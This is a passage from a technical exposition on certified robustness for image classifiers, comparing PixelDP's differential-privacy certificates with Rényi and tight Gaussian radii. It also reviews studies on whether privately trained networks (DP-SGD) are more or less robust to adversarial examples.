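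The classical formula doesn't work at $\varepsilon = 0$, because the noise it requires grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. A better estimate of the Gaussian tail wouldn't fix this. The privacy loss has a positive mean, so it exceeds 0 with probability above one half at any distance. Without the subtracted term, no amount of noise is enough to prove $\delta < 0.5$ at $\varepsilon = 0$. Balle and Wang also give a simpler rule for this case, $\sigma = L/2\delta$, which follows from a standard inequality between total variation and Kullback–Leibler divergence. It would certify a radius of $0.98\sigma$ in the running example.

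### The limit on $\varepsilon$

Removing only PixelDP's limit of $\varepsilon \le 1$ gives the radius of $0.80\sigma$ mentioned earlier, at $\varepsilon = 2$. This radius is correct under the exact condition, because the classical formula gives $\delta = 0.053$ there, well above the true value of 0.004.

With exact $\delta$, the limit $\varepsilon \le 1$ doesn't reduce the radius at $p_A = 0.99$, because the best $\varepsilon$ is 0, but it does for more confident classifiers. Under the limit, PixelDP's condition can't certify more than about $1.37\sigma$, even at $p_A = 1$. Without it, the radius grows indefinitely as $p_A$ approaches 1, but slowly. At $p_A = 0.999$ the radius is $1.42\sigma$, with $\varepsilon$ around 2.5, while the tight bound gives $3.09\sigma$.

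### A weak bound on the winning label

The remaining loss comes from the bound that Lecuyer and colleagues use for the winner's fall:

$$p_A' \ge e^{-\varepsilon}(p_A - \delta).$$

As with Laplace noise, one can instead apply the privacy inequality to the complementary event, that the classifier returns any other label. This gives

$$p_A' \ge 1 - e^{\varepsilon}(1 - p_A) - \delta.$$

Both bounds are correct, but they can differ greatly. In the running example, with $\varepsilon = 1$ and the exact $\delta$ of 0.0126, PixelDP's form shows only that A keeps a probability of at least 0.360 under an attack of size $0.555\sigma$. Using the complementary event raises that lower bound to 0.960, close to the true worst case of 0.962, which comes from the half-space.

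The difference arises because the two forms apply the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ to different probabilities. PixelDP's form divides A's large probability by 2.7, while the other form multiplies the small probability of an error by 2.7, which turns 1% into only 2.7%.

Subtracting one bound from the other shows that the complementary event gives the better result whenever

$$1 - p_A < \frac{1 - \delta}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

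The right-hand side is at most one half, so PixelDP's form is at least as good when A has less than half the probability. This is why it can certify an image when the probability is spread over many labels and none has a majority.

In the two-label case, A keeps its lead if the complementary bound leaves it above one half. The effect of each repair on the running example depends on which others accompany it:

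| Version of the privacy argument | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| PixelDP as published | $0.555\sigma$ |
| Complementary event, classical $\delta$, $\varepsilon \le 1$ | $0.717\sigma$ |
| No limit on $\varepsilon$, classical $\delta$ | $0.80\sigma$ |
| Exact $\delta$ | $1.32\sigma$ |
| Exact $\delta$ and complementary event, $\varepsilon \le 1$ | $1.90\sigma$ |
| Tight bound | $2.33\sigma$ |

Exact calibration makes the largest difference of any single change. Using the complementary event as well makes the privacy argument match the Rényi bound. The entire remaining gap comes from the limit on $\varepsilon$, and removing that limit recovers the tight radius.

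### Where the Rényi argument loses radius

The Rényi argument has no comparable error in its treatment of the noise. The divergence between two Gaussians, $\alpha r^2/2\sigma^2$, is exact, and so is the smallest divergence between label distributions that can change the winning label. The loss must therefore come from the data-processing inequality, which Li and colleagues use to get from noisy images to labels.

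Replacing each noisy image with its label preserves the divergence if the density ratio $\rho$ is the same for all images with the same label. *Law invariant risk measures and information divergences* (2015) proves this for a very general class of divergences. Some divergences can be preserved even when the ratio varies among images with the same label, but Kullback and Leibler showed that theirs can't. *Sufficiency of Rényi divergences* (2023) notes that the same is true of suitable f-divergences, a broad class of measures built from the density ratio.

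Rényi divergence of a finite order above 1 behaves the same way. The convexity argument behind the data-processing inequality gives equality only if all the ratios within each label's region are the same.

For shifted Gaussians, the ratio $\rho$ increases steadily along the direction of the attack, so it varies within any region that has positive probability. Every base classifier with finitely many labels therefore loses some divergence. Van Erven and Harremoës show that a fine enough partition can make this loss arbitrarily small, but a classifier with two labels has only two regions.

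We can measure the loss at the tight radius of $2.326\sigma$, with the worst-case half-space as the base classifier. In the region labelled A, $\rho$ ranges from nearly 0 to 15 and averages 0.505. In the region labelled B, it ranges from 15 to infinity and averages 50. At order 1.4, the best order here, the divergence between the noisy images is 3.79, but the divergence between the labels is only 2.55, about a third less. The divergence grows with the square of the distance, so the certified radius is $\sqrt{2.55/3.79} \approx 82\%$ of the tight one.

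*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* describes the same loss in terms of what an attacker can do. A real attacker can only shift the noise distribution, but a proof based on divergence must also hold for every other distribution that is close enough to the original, even though no attacker can produce them.

In the running example, the distribution that limits the Rényi bound is the noise around $x$ with its density multiplied by 0.505 wherever the classifier returns A and by 50 wherever it returns B. Each label then has probability one half. Because the density ratio is constant on each region, the Rényi divergence between this distribution and the original noise equals the divergence between their label probabilities. At order 1.4, it matches the divergence of a Gaussian shifted by $1.91\sigma$. Beyond that distance, this distribution satisfies the Rényi bounds at every order,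 so even combining them can't exclude it, although it isn't a shifted Gaussian.

Laplace noise avoids the loss. If a Laplace distribution of scale $\lambda$ moves by $L$ along one coordinate, the density ratio equals its maximum, $e^{L/\lambda}$, at every point beyond the new centre. At the tight L1 radius, these points make up exactly the worst-case region for B. The divergence of infinite order depends only on the largest ratio, which the labels preserve, so the Rényi bound is tight for Laplace noise with two labels.

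### How the Rényi loss changes with confidence

Suppose the classifier is barely confident, with $p_A = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta$ for a small $\eta$. The generalised mean in the Rényi formula is then about $\tfrac{1}{2} - \alpha\eta^2$, so the divergence needed to change the label is about $2\alpha\eta^2$. Solving $\alpha r^2/2\sigma^2 = 2\alpha\eta^2$ gives $r = 2\eta\sigma$. The order $\alpha$ cancels, so all orders give the same radius at low confidence.

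The tight radius for small $\eta$ is $\sqrt{2\pi}\,\eta\sigma \approx 2.51\eta\sigma$, since the standard Gaussian density at 0 is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$. The Rényi bound therefore gives $2/\sqrt{2\pi} = \sqrt{2/\pi}$, or 79.8%, of the tight radius.

At the other extreme, let $q = 1 - p_A$ be very small. The generalised mean is then close to $2^{1/(\alpha-1)}q$, and choosing the best order gives

$$R_{\text{Rényi}} \approx \sigma\left(\sqrt{2\ln(1/q)} - \sqrt{2\ln 2}\right).$$

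The tight radius also grows like $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/q)}$, with a correction that shrinks to zero. The ratio of the two radii therefore approaches 1, while the difference between them keeps growing, towards $\sqrt{2\ln 2}\,\sigma \approx 1.18\sigma$:

| $1 - p_A$ | Rényi radius | Tight radius | Share kept | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-1}$ | $1.03\sigma$ | $1.28\sigma$ | 81% | $0.25\sigma$ |
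| $10^{-2}$ | $1.91\sigma$ | $2.33\sigma$ | 82% | $0.42\sigma$ |
| $10^{-3}$ | $2.58\sigma$ | $3.09\sigma$ | 83% | $0.51\sigma$ |
| $10^{-6}$ | $4.09\sigma$ | $4.75\sigma$ | 86% | $0.66\sigma$ |
| $10^{-12}$ | $6.26\sigma$ | $7.03\sigma$ | 89% | $0.77\sigma$ |

The last rows can't be reached in practice, because showing with 99.9% confidence that $1 - p_A$ is at most $10^{-12}$ would require running the network about seven trillion times on a single image and getting label A every time. With 100,000 runs, the Rényi bound gives at most 85% of the tight radius.

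## Can a privacy argument reach the tight radius?

In the running example, a single privacy guarantee of the kind PixelDP used can certify the full tight radius of $2.326\sigma$. The proof needs an $\varepsilon$ well above PixelDP's limit of 1, the exact $\delta$ for Gaussian noise, and the form of the inequality that bounds the probability of the labels other than A.

Suppose an attacker moves the image by $2.326\sigma$, and take $\varepsilon = 2.706$, so that $e^{\varepsilon} = 14.97$. Balle and Wang's exact formula gives

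$$\delta = \Phi(1.163 - 1.163) - 14.97\,\Phi(-2.326) = 0.5 - 0.150 = 0.350.$$

Before the attack, the labels other than A have a total probability of 0.01. After it, they have at most $14.97 \times 0.01 + 0.350 = 0.500$. At any shorter distance, the exact $\delta$ for this $\varepsilon$ is smaller, so A keeps its majority. With the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta = 0.350$, PixelDP's bound on the winner shows only that A keeps a probability of at least $(0.99 - 0.350)/14.97 \approx 0.043$.

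Other values of $\varepsilon$ also give correct certificates, but smaller ones:

| $\varepsilon$ | Largest $\delta$ that leaves A a majority | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.490 | $1.32\sigma$ |
| 1 | 0.473 | $1.90\sigma$ |
| 2 | 0.426 | $2.24\sigma$ |
| 2.71 | 0.350 | $2.33\sigma$ |
| 3 | 0.299 | $2.31\sigma$ |
| 3.5 | 0.169 | $2.13\sigma$ |

With two labels, the best choice is always $\varepsilon = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)\right)^2$, which is 0.35 for $p_A = 0.8$ and 4.77 for $p_A = 0.999$. It passes 1 at $p_A \approx 0.92$, so for less confident predictions, PixelDP's limit of $\varepsilon \le 1$ would not reduce the radius if the rest of the proof were exact.

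### Privacy as a limit on tests

One pair can do this because a privacy guarantee is equivalent to a statement about hypothesis tests, and the tight bound also comes from a hypothesis test. Su (2024), in *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy*, credits Wasserman and Zhou with recognising this equivalence in 2010 and Kairouz and colleagues with refining it.

Suppose an observer sees one output of a private procedure $M$ and has to decide whether the input was $x$ or its neighbour $x'$. A false positive means answering $x'$ when the input was $x$, and a false negative means answering $x$ when it was $x'$. A simple test is a set $S$ of outputs for which the observer answers $x'$. Its false-positive rate is $a = \Pr[M(x) \in S]$, and its false-negative rate is $b = 1 - \Pr[M(x') \in S]$. Substituting these into the privacy inequality gives

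$$b \ge 1 - \delta - e^{\varepsilon} a.$$

Swapping the inputs gives the same inequality with $a$ and $b$ exchanged. The definition of differential privacy covers every set $S$, so it holds exactly when every test satisfies both inequalities. Balle, Barthe and colleagues (2019) start from this equivalence in *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Rényi Differential Privacy* and ask which other privacy definitions have one like it.

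As in the Neyman–Pearson argument, the base classifier is such a test, where any label other than A counts as the answer $x'$. In the running example, its false-positive rate is 0.01, and its false-negative rate is the probability that it still returns A after the attack.

### Two curves

*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) replaced the pair $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ with a curve. For two neighbouring inputs, the trade-off function gives the lowest false-negative rate that any test can reach at each false-positive rate $a$. A procedure satisfies $f$-differential privacy, or $f$-DP, if this function never falls below a chosen curve $f$ for any pair of neighbours. (This $f$ is neither the base classifier nor the $f$ in "f-divergence".) A higher curve means more privacy, and the highest possible curve is the line $1 - a$, which describes an observer who can only guess.

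For a single pair $(\varepsilon, \delta)$, the curve consists of straight pieces:

$$f_{\varepsilon,\delta}(a) = \max\left\{0,\; 1 - \delta - e^{\varepsilon} a,\; e^{-\varepsilon}(1 - \delta - a)\right\}.$$

It starts at height $1 - \delta$ and falls with slope $-e^{\varepsilon}$ until $a = (1-\delta)/(1 + e^{\varepsilon})$. From there it falls more gently, with slope $-e^{-\varepsilon}$, and reaches zero at $a = 1 - \delta$.

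These pieces explain much of PixelDP's loss. At $a = 1 - p_A$, the steep piece is the bound from the complementary event, and the gentle piece is PixelDP's bound on the winner. A confident prediction has a small $a$, which puts it left of the corner, where the steep piece is higher and so gives the tighter bound.

For Gaussian noise and an attack of size $r$, the curve is smooth. The best test is the half-space from the Neyman–Pearson argument, and its error rates give

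$$G_{\mu}(a) = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(1 - a) - \mu\right), \qquad \mu = \frac{r}{\sigma}.$$

At $\mu = 1$, for example, an observer who allows 5% false positives has at least 74% false negatives. Dong and colleagues describe $\mu = 0.5$ as reasonably private and $\mu = 1$ as borderline. They describe $\mu = 3$ as basically non-private, since an observer can then keep both error rates at 7%. In the running example, $\mu$ is 2.326 at the tight radius, and an observer can keep both error rates as low as 12%.

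The Gaussian curve also remains exact for larger attacks. Dong and colleagues proved that multiplying the distance between neighbours by $k$ multiplies $\mu$ by $k$. For example, an attack of size $2\sigma$ can be treated as two steps of size $\sigma$. In the running example, the first step raises the largest possible probability of another label from 0.01 to 0.092, and the second raises it to 0.372, which matches a direct calculation at $2\sigma$. The single pair $\varepsilon = 1$, $\delta = 0.127$ is also exact for a step of size $\sigma$, but applying it twice gives 0.154 and then 0.546, so the certificate fails.

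### The privacy curve and the trade-off function

The smallest valid $\delta$ for every $\varepsilon$ makes up the privacy curve, and it carries the same information as the trade-off function. For each $\varepsilon$, the line $1 - \delta(\varepsilon) - e^{\varepsilon} a$ can't rise above the trade-off function, because every test satisfies the privacy inequality. It must also touch the function somewhere, or a smaller $\delta$ would be valid. Trade-off functions are convex, so the highest of all these lines at each $a$ reproduces the function. Going the other way,

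$$\delta(\varepsilon) = 1 - \min_{0 \le a \le 1}\left(f(a) + e^{\varepsilon} a\right).$$

Dong and colleagues state this with the convex conjugate, which describes a convex curve by its tangent lines. Their version uses only $\varepsilon \ge 0$ and assumes that swapping the two inputs leaves the curve unchanged, as it does for Gaussian noise. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) also allows negative $\varepsilon$, which extends the result to curves that change when the inputs are swapped.

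In the running example, the pair $(2.71, 0.35)$ gives the tangent to $G_{2.326}$ at $a = 0.01$. A certificate for two labels needs the height of the curve only at that point, so one tangent is enough. Dong and colleagues warn that keeping only the pairs with small $\delta$ generally loses information. Privacy work needs a small $\delta$, but requiring one here would discard the tangent that the certificate uses.

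For Laplace noise, the first part of the trade-off function is the straight line $1 - e^{L/\lambda} a$, which is why the pair $\varepsilon = L/\lambda$, $\delta = 0$ already gave the tight L1 radius.

### From the trade-off function to the label

Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, used $f$-DP to connect the tight certificate with its origins in privacy. (Lécuyer, who led the PixelDP work, is one of the authors.) Their Proposition 2.1 covers any noisy classifier that satisfies $f$-DP for all images within distance $r$ of each other. The label A is safe at every such image $x'$ if

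$$f(1 - p_A) > 1 - f(p_B).$$

The proof turns the classifier into two tests:

- Answer $x'$ whenever the label is B. The false-positive rate is $p_B$, so the false-negative rate is at least $f(p_B)$. The probability of B at $x'$ is therefore at most $1 - f(p_B)$. The same limit applies to every other rival, because none has a probability above $p_B$ at $x$ and $f$ never increases.
- Answer $x'$ whenever the label is anything except A. The false-positive rate is $1 - p_A$, and a false negative now means that the classifier returns A at $x'$. The probability of A at $x'$ is therefore at least $f(1 - p_A)$.

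If the lower limit for A exceeds the upper limit for its rivals, A wins. Lyu and colleagues also accept equality, though a tie is then possible. The proof works for scores between 0 and 1 as well as for votes, because a test can output $x'$ with any probability.

Corollary 2.2 applies this to Gaussian noise. The noisy image satisfies $f$-DP with $f = G_{r/\sigma}$, and so does the label, because any test on the label is also a test on the noisy image. Substituting $G_{r/\sigma}$ and using $\Phi^{-1}(1-p) = -\Phi^{-1}(p)$ turns the condition into

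$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right) > \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

The two sides are the limits that Cohen and colleagues derived from half-spaces, so solving for $r$ gives exactly their radius. Lyu and colleagues kept the outline of PixelDP's privacy argument and changed only the description of the noise and the way the proof applies it to each label. They aimed to certify defences with several steps, and the corollary re-proves a known result.

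### Two values of $\varepsilon$ when no label has a majority

With more than two labels, the certificate depends on the height of the curve at both $1 - p_A$ and $p_B$, and the tangents at those points usually have different slopes. PixelDP uses the same $\varepsilon$ at both points. A theorem in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* starts from the privacy curve and uses a separately chosen $\varepsilon$ at each point.

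Suppose A has probability 40% and no other label has more than 10%. The tight radius is $0.514\sigma$, while PixelDP certifies $0.214\sigma$. At the tight radius, the best pair for the winner is $\varepsilon = 0.262$ and $\delta = 0.112$, and PixelDP's form of the inequality gives

$$p_A' \ge e^{-0.262}(0.4 - 0.112) \approx 0.221.$$

The best pair for the rival is $\varepsilon = 0.527$ and $\delta = 0.052$, which gives

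$$p_B' \le e^{0.527} \times 0.1 + 0.052 \approx 0.221.$$

The two limits meet at this distance, as expected. PixelDP's inequality for the winner is exact here because $1 - p_A = 0.6$ lies to the right of the corner. With exact $\delta$ and a single shared $\varepsilon$, the radius is already about $0.50\sigma$, so nearly all the lost radius in this case came from the classical noise formula.

### The hockey-stick divergence

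The smallest valid $\delta$ is itself a measure of the difference between two distributions. For densities $p$ and $q$ and a positive number $\lambda$, the hockey-stick divergence is

$$H_{\lambda}(P \| Q) = \int \max\left(0,\; p(y) - \lambda q(y)\right) dy.$$

The hockey-stick divergence is named after the graph of $\max(0, t - \lambda)$, which is flat up to $\lambda$ and then rises linearly. *Three Variants of Differential Privacy* (Asoodeh, Liao and colleagues, 2020) uses the fact that a procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private exactly when this divergence, with $\lambda = e^{\varepsilon}$, is at most $\delta$ between its output distributions on any two neighbouring inputs. At $\lambda = 1$, the divergence equals the total variation distance.

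Let $P$ be the noise around the attacked image and $Q$ the noise around the original, with densities $p$ and $q$. The integral counts only outputs where the density ratio $p/q$ exceeds $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ is a cutoff for that ratio. In the running example, the ratio at the boundary of the worst half-space is 15, and its logarithm, 2.71, is the best value of $\varepsilon$. The best $\varepsilon$ in the privacy argument is therefore the logarithm of the threshold in the Neyman–Pearson test.

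The hockey-stick divergence is also an f-divergence, so the tight bound fits into the general method that Dvijotham and colleagues present in *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences*. Their method lets the attacker use any distribution that is close enough to the original noise under several chosen divergences. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* explains that finding the worst such distribution reduces to a search over the probabilities of A, of B, and of all other labels combined.

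Dvijotham and colleagues showed that the method gives the tight bound if it uses the hockey-stick divergences for every $\lambda$. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* notes that nobody can do this in practice, and that hockey-stick divergences are generally harder to estimate than Rényi divergences. For Gaussian noise, the exact formula removes this difficulty. With two labels, $p_A$ determines the single $\lambda$ needed.

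### Why Rényi guarantees lose information about tests

Rényi differential privacy bounds a different divergence, and turning its guarantee into a statement about tests can lose information. Balle and colleagues explained why by asking how much of a divergence remains when an observer groups all outputs into two sets. Separating the outputs where $p > \lambda q$ from the rest preserves the hockey-stick divergence completely. Grouping outputs into two sets generally reduces a Rényi divergence of finite order, and no fixed number of sets is always enough to preserve it.

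The counterexample compares three equally likely outcomes with a very uneven distribution. If the uneven probabilities are 0.4%, 5.9% and 93.8%, the order-2 divergence is 3.48, and grouping the outcomes into two sets preserves at most 3.43. This loss is small, but it is much larger for Gaussian noise, as the Rényi certificate showed.

Privacy researchers often convert a Rényi guarantee into ordinary $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ pairs. If the divergence of order $\alpha$ is at most $\gamma$, the standard conversion is

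$$\delta = e^{-(\alpha - 1)(\varepsilon - \gamma)}, \qquad \varepsilon > \gamma.$$

Asoodeh and colleagues call this conversion loose and derive the best possible one for a single order. Balle and colleagues had already improved the formula by multiplying $\delta$ by a factor that depends on the order, which is one quarter at order 2. If we apply each conversion to Gaussian noise and choose the best $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$, the running example gives:

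| Description of the Gaussian noise | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| Rényi divergence, standard conversion | $1.37\sigma$ |
| Rényi divergence, conversion of Balle and colleagues | $1.86\sigma$ |
| Rényi divergence, best possible conversion | $1.91\sigma$ |
| Exact privacy curve | $2.33\sigma$ |

The best conversion gives the same radius as the direct argument of Li and colleagues, which compares label distributions without passing through $(\varepsilon, \delta)$.

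We can try to close the remaining gap by using many orders at once. Each order gives a lower limit on the trade-off function, and we take the highest limit at every false-positive rate. *Optimal Accounting of Differential Privacy via Characteristic Function* (2021) conjectured that no better rule exists, and Riess, Gomez and colleagues (2026) proved it in *Optimal conversion from Rényi Differential Privacy to f-Differential Privacy*. Their rule uses all orders from ½ upwards and bounds the divergence in both directions.

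In the running example, the radius stays at $1.91\sigma$ even with the extra orders and the second direction. At the tight radius, the true trade-off function guarantees a probability of at least 0.50 for A, while the combined Rényi bounds guarantee only about 0.29.

The proof constructs a procedure that satisfies all the Rényi bounds and reaches the limit exactly. The procedure is a form of randomised response, a survey method in which people give their true answer only with some probability. In the running example, it has the same role as the reweighted noise that limited the Rényi certificate. One of its two outputs has probability 0.01 for the original input and 0.5 for the altered one.

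The privacy argument loses tightness because it uses only upper bounds on the Rényi divergences. Their exact values at all orders would determine the distribution of the density ratio, and therefore the trade-off function.

A result by Su shows how misleading this can be. Take one coin that lands heads 73% of the time and another that lands heads 27% of the time. An observer who sees one toss of a coin chosen at random can identify it with probability 73%. For two Gaussians a distance $\sigma$ apart, the probability from one draw is only 69%. Yet the Rényi divergence is larger for the Gaussians at every order above 1, because it gives heavy weight to rare outcomes in the tails. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the Gaussians are indeed easier to tell apart, with a false-negative rate of 91% against 97% for the coins.

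Comparing trade-off functions can't produce this kind of misleading ranking. Blackwell proved in 1950 that if one pair of distributions has a trade-off function at least as high as another's everywhere, some random post-processing turns the pair that is easier to tell apart into the harder one. Every divergence that satisfies the data-processing inequality is then at least as large for the easier pair. The trade-off functions of the coins and the Gaussians cross, so neither pair is harder to tell apart in every test.

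## What does the comparison with privacy explain, and where does it mislead?

Much of the mathematics of differential privacy applies unchanged to robustness certificates, because trade-off functions work the same way for hospital databases and photographs. But privacy and certification use the same inequality for different purposes, so some practices that make sense for protecting a database reduce the certified radius. The shared vocabulary can also suggest that a certificate protects people's data, which it doesn't.

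### What carries over

A hospital that wants to protect whole families has to redefine which databases are neighbours, and an engineer who switches from L1 to L2 attacks has to redefine which images are neighbours. Both then have to match the noise to the new definition. This is partly why PixelDP did poorly against L-infinity attacks, since the exact L-infinity sensitivity of a layer is hard to compute and Lecuyer and colleagues used looser bounds instead.

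Post-processing explains why the certificates don't depend on the network's architecture. In the proof, a neural network is just another computation on noisy data.

Group privacy explains how the guarantee weakens as the attack grows. For a hospital, protection for groups is usually an extra on top of protection for individuals, but a robustness certificate depends on it. The certified radius is the largest distance at which the weakened guarantee still ensures that the predicted label doesn't change.

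### One definition for both

Pinot, Yger and colleagues (2019), in *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples*, went further and argued that the two properties are the same. They call a random procedure $M$ Rényi-private if

$$D_\alpha(M(x) \,\|\, M(x')) \le \varepsilon$$

for all inputs $x$ and $x'$ within a distance $r$ of each other. Their definition of robustness is the one from Pinot's earlier paper, which sets the same limit but lets it fail for a small share of images. Without such exceptions, the two conditions agree for almost every input that the data can produce.

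The proof takes one line, because Pinot and colleagues defined robustness as stability of the whole output distribution. Under the usual definition, a classifier is robust if its predicted label doesn't change. For deterministic classifiers, their definition reduces to the usual one if the divergence is replaced by a distance that is 0 for equal outputs and 1 otherwise.

For a noisy classifier, the two definitions can give different results. When two inputs are $\sigma$ apart, Gaussian noise limits the order-2 Rényi divergence to 1. With two labels and $p_A = 0.99$, changing the label requires a divergence of at least 3.23, so the label is safe. With $p_A = 0.6$ it requires only 0.04, so the bound of 1 doesn't rule out a change. The equivalence therefore can't certify anything until someone measures $p_A$.

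The privacy guarantee also applies to a single run on a noisy image, whereas the robustness guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, which returns the most likely label. The smoothed classifier is deterministic, so wherever its label changes, an observer can tell two almost identical images apart with certainty from their labels. It can therefore be private only if it returns the same label for every image.

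Pinot and colleagues expected their result to let designers who need only robustness borrow noise mechanisms from privacy research, as PixelDP had already done, and to let those who need only privacy adapt software that tests robustness. For tasks that need both, such as image or voice classification, they suggested using the same tools to solve both problems. This can work, but the noise usually has to protect different data for privacy than for robustness.

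### Every output or only the winner

A privacy guarantee covers every output, including rare ones. Suppose a hospital's procedure produces a certain output with probability one in a million without Mr X's record and one in a thousand with it. Anyone who sees that output has strong evidence that Mr X is in the data. The same thousandfold increase in the probability of a rare label doesn't change a classifier's prediction, because the classifier returns the most probable label.

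Strong privacy is not necessary for robustness. If an attack changes the probabilities of two labels from 99% and 1% to 60% and 40%, the runner-up becomes 40 times more likely. With $\delta = 0$, this requires an $\varepsilon$ of at least 3.7, which is weak privacy, yet the predicted label stays the same.

Privacy isn't sufficient by itself either. If an attack changes the probabilities of two labels from 50.1% and 49.9% to 49.9% and 50.1%, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.004 covers the change, but the predicted label flips. A privacy guarantee is sufficient if the winning label also has a large enough lead, and Proposition 1 of Lecuyer and colleagues gives the size required.

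This is why the certified radius varies between images while the noise stays the same. A hospital can't adjust its privacy guarantee to its data. It has to promise a value of $\varepsilon$ that applies to every database it might hold, and a value calculated from the actual records could reveal something about them. A certificate can use all the classifier's outputs for one image, but it applies only to that image, and certifying another requires running the classifier on that one too.

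### A formula made for small $\delta$

A large $\delta$ can expose someone's record, but in a certificate it only weakens the bound on a probability. The pair $\varepsilon = 2.71$, $\delta = 0.35$, which certifies the tight radius in the running example, would be useless as a privacy guarantee.

This difference explains much of PixelDP's lost radius. Lecuyer and colleagues took a formula that worked reasonably well for privacy and used it where it is very loose. At $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, which is typical of privacy work, the classical Gaussian formula gives a standard deviation about 30% larger than necessary. A hospital can tolerate that much extra noise, and the limit $\varepsilon \le 1$ matters little to someone who wants strong privacy. At $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.246$, the values behind PixelDP's radius in the running example, the formula gives 2.4 times the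 necessary standard deviation.

### Repeated draws

Certification uses too many noisy copies of an image to keep it private. With $\sigma = 0.25$, anyone who saw 100,000 copies could average them and recover each pixel value to within about 0.2 on the 0–255 scale. But Lecuyer and colleagues point out that their averaging procedure isn't meant to be private, so the rules for adding up privacy losses don't apply to it, and an extra run only adds computing time.

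### Whose data does the noise protect?

Lecuyer and colleagues say explicitly that PixelDP's training procedure gives no privacy to the training data, although the name can suggest that the system protects the people whose photographs were used to train it.

The standard method for protecting training data is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. For each example in a small batch, ordinary training computes a gradient, which shows how to change the weights to reduce the error on that example. DP-SGD clips these gradients, shortening any that exceed a fixed length. This limits the sensitivity, because no single example can move the weights by more than a fixed amount. DP-SGD then sums the gradients, adds Gaussian noise in proportion to the clipping length, and updates the weights.

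| | DP-SGD | PixelDP |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the random procedure | the training set | the image to classify |
| One record | one training example | one pixel value |
| Output | the network's weights | scores for each label |
| Noise that the proof relies on | in every training step | in every prediction |

Privacy and robustness guarantees do not imply each other. If a company ignores its customers' private photographs and releases a network trained only on public ones, the customers have perfect privacy, with $\varepsilon = 0$, but the network can be as fragile as any other. Conversely, a network with large certified radii could contain copies of its training photographs in weights that have no effect on its predictions. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether private training makes networks more or less robust in practice.

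### Evidence that private training reduces robustness

Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, trained the same small network on MNIST with and without DP-SGD. The private version had $\varepsilon$ below 5 at $\delta = 10^{-6}$. It classified 96.5% of unaltered digits correctly, compared with 99.1% for the ordinary network.

They then attacked both networks. The simplest attack takes one step along the sign of the gradient, moving every pixel value by the same amount. It widened the accuracy gap between the networks from 2.6 percentage points to as much as 15.4, at an L-infinity size of 0.12. Under a stronger attack of size 0.1, which takes 40 smaller steps, the ordinary network got 80.4% right and the private one 60.9%. The estimated L2 distance from an image to the nearest wrong label was also 16% shorter for the private network.

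The private network was also less accurate on images with common kinds of damage. Across 31 kinds, its average accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 90.7% for the ordinary network. Brightening the images reduced its accuracy to 27.6%, while the ordinary network's was 96.7%.

In one result, however, the private network kept more of its accuracy under strong attacks when it was trained with a very large clipping length, and therefore a lot of noise. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, investigated whether this improvement was real. They trained two kinds of network on MNIST and attacked 1,000 images per experiment. One of their attack methods uses only the network's predicted labels, not its gradients.

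On one of the two architectures, with large noise and clipping length, the gradient-based attack stopped improving after about ten steps and never fooled the network on every image. This didn't happen on the other architecture. Boenisch and colleagues attributed the plateau to gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the gradients are useless for finding them. They concluded that the private networks were generally less robust than the ordinary ones, although some private settings matched or beat the ordinary network under the gradient-based attack on only one architecture.

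Clipping and noise may cause the harm by slowing training, as *Augment then Smooth* points out. A network that hasn't finished learning often has large gradients at test images, which makes attacks easier. Clipping may also contribute by reducing the influence of rare or difficult examples. On MNIST, DP-SGD left one group of test images with much larger gradients than the rest.

In *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, Xu and Chen (2026) explain theoretically how the noise in DP-SGD can make a network with one hidden layer more vulnerable to attack. The noise pushes the weights in random directions unrelated to the labels, and an attacker can exploit those directions. Their upper bound on the error under attack after $T$ training steps contains a term proportional to $\sqrt{T}\,\sigma_n$, where $\sigma_n$ is the standard deviation of the privacy noise. A larger upper bound doesn't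 prove that the error is larger, but on synthetic data the error under attack did rise with the noise for some groups of examples. Their experiments with attacked MNIST and CIFAR-10 images kept the privacy level fixed and varied the width of an empty border around the picture, so they don't isolate the effect of privacy.

### Evidence that it doesn't have to

Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, argued that earlier experiments had used poor training settings. They started from a network pretrained on public images and trained it on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 2$. The private network classified 72% of images correctly under L2 attacks of size 0.5, 9 points more than its non-private counterpart. Under L-infinity attacks of size 4/255, it classified 69% correctly, 16 points more than the non-private network.

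Another of their experiments suggests why studies disagree. They varied only the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step and doesn't affect the privacy guarantee, and attacked the networks with an L-infinity size of 2/255:

| Network and learning rate | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Private, most accurate | 92.7% | 27.0% |
| Private, most robust | 89.5% | 81.0% |
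| Non-private, most accurate | 94.6% | 55.9% |
| Non-private, most robust | 94.3% | 79.6% |

If we choose each network's learning rate for ordinary accuracy, the private network is far less robust. If we choose it for robustness, the two networks are almost equally robust, but the private one loses about 5 points of ordinary accuracy. A researcher who tunes for accuracy, as is usual, would therefore conclude that privacy seriously harms robustness.

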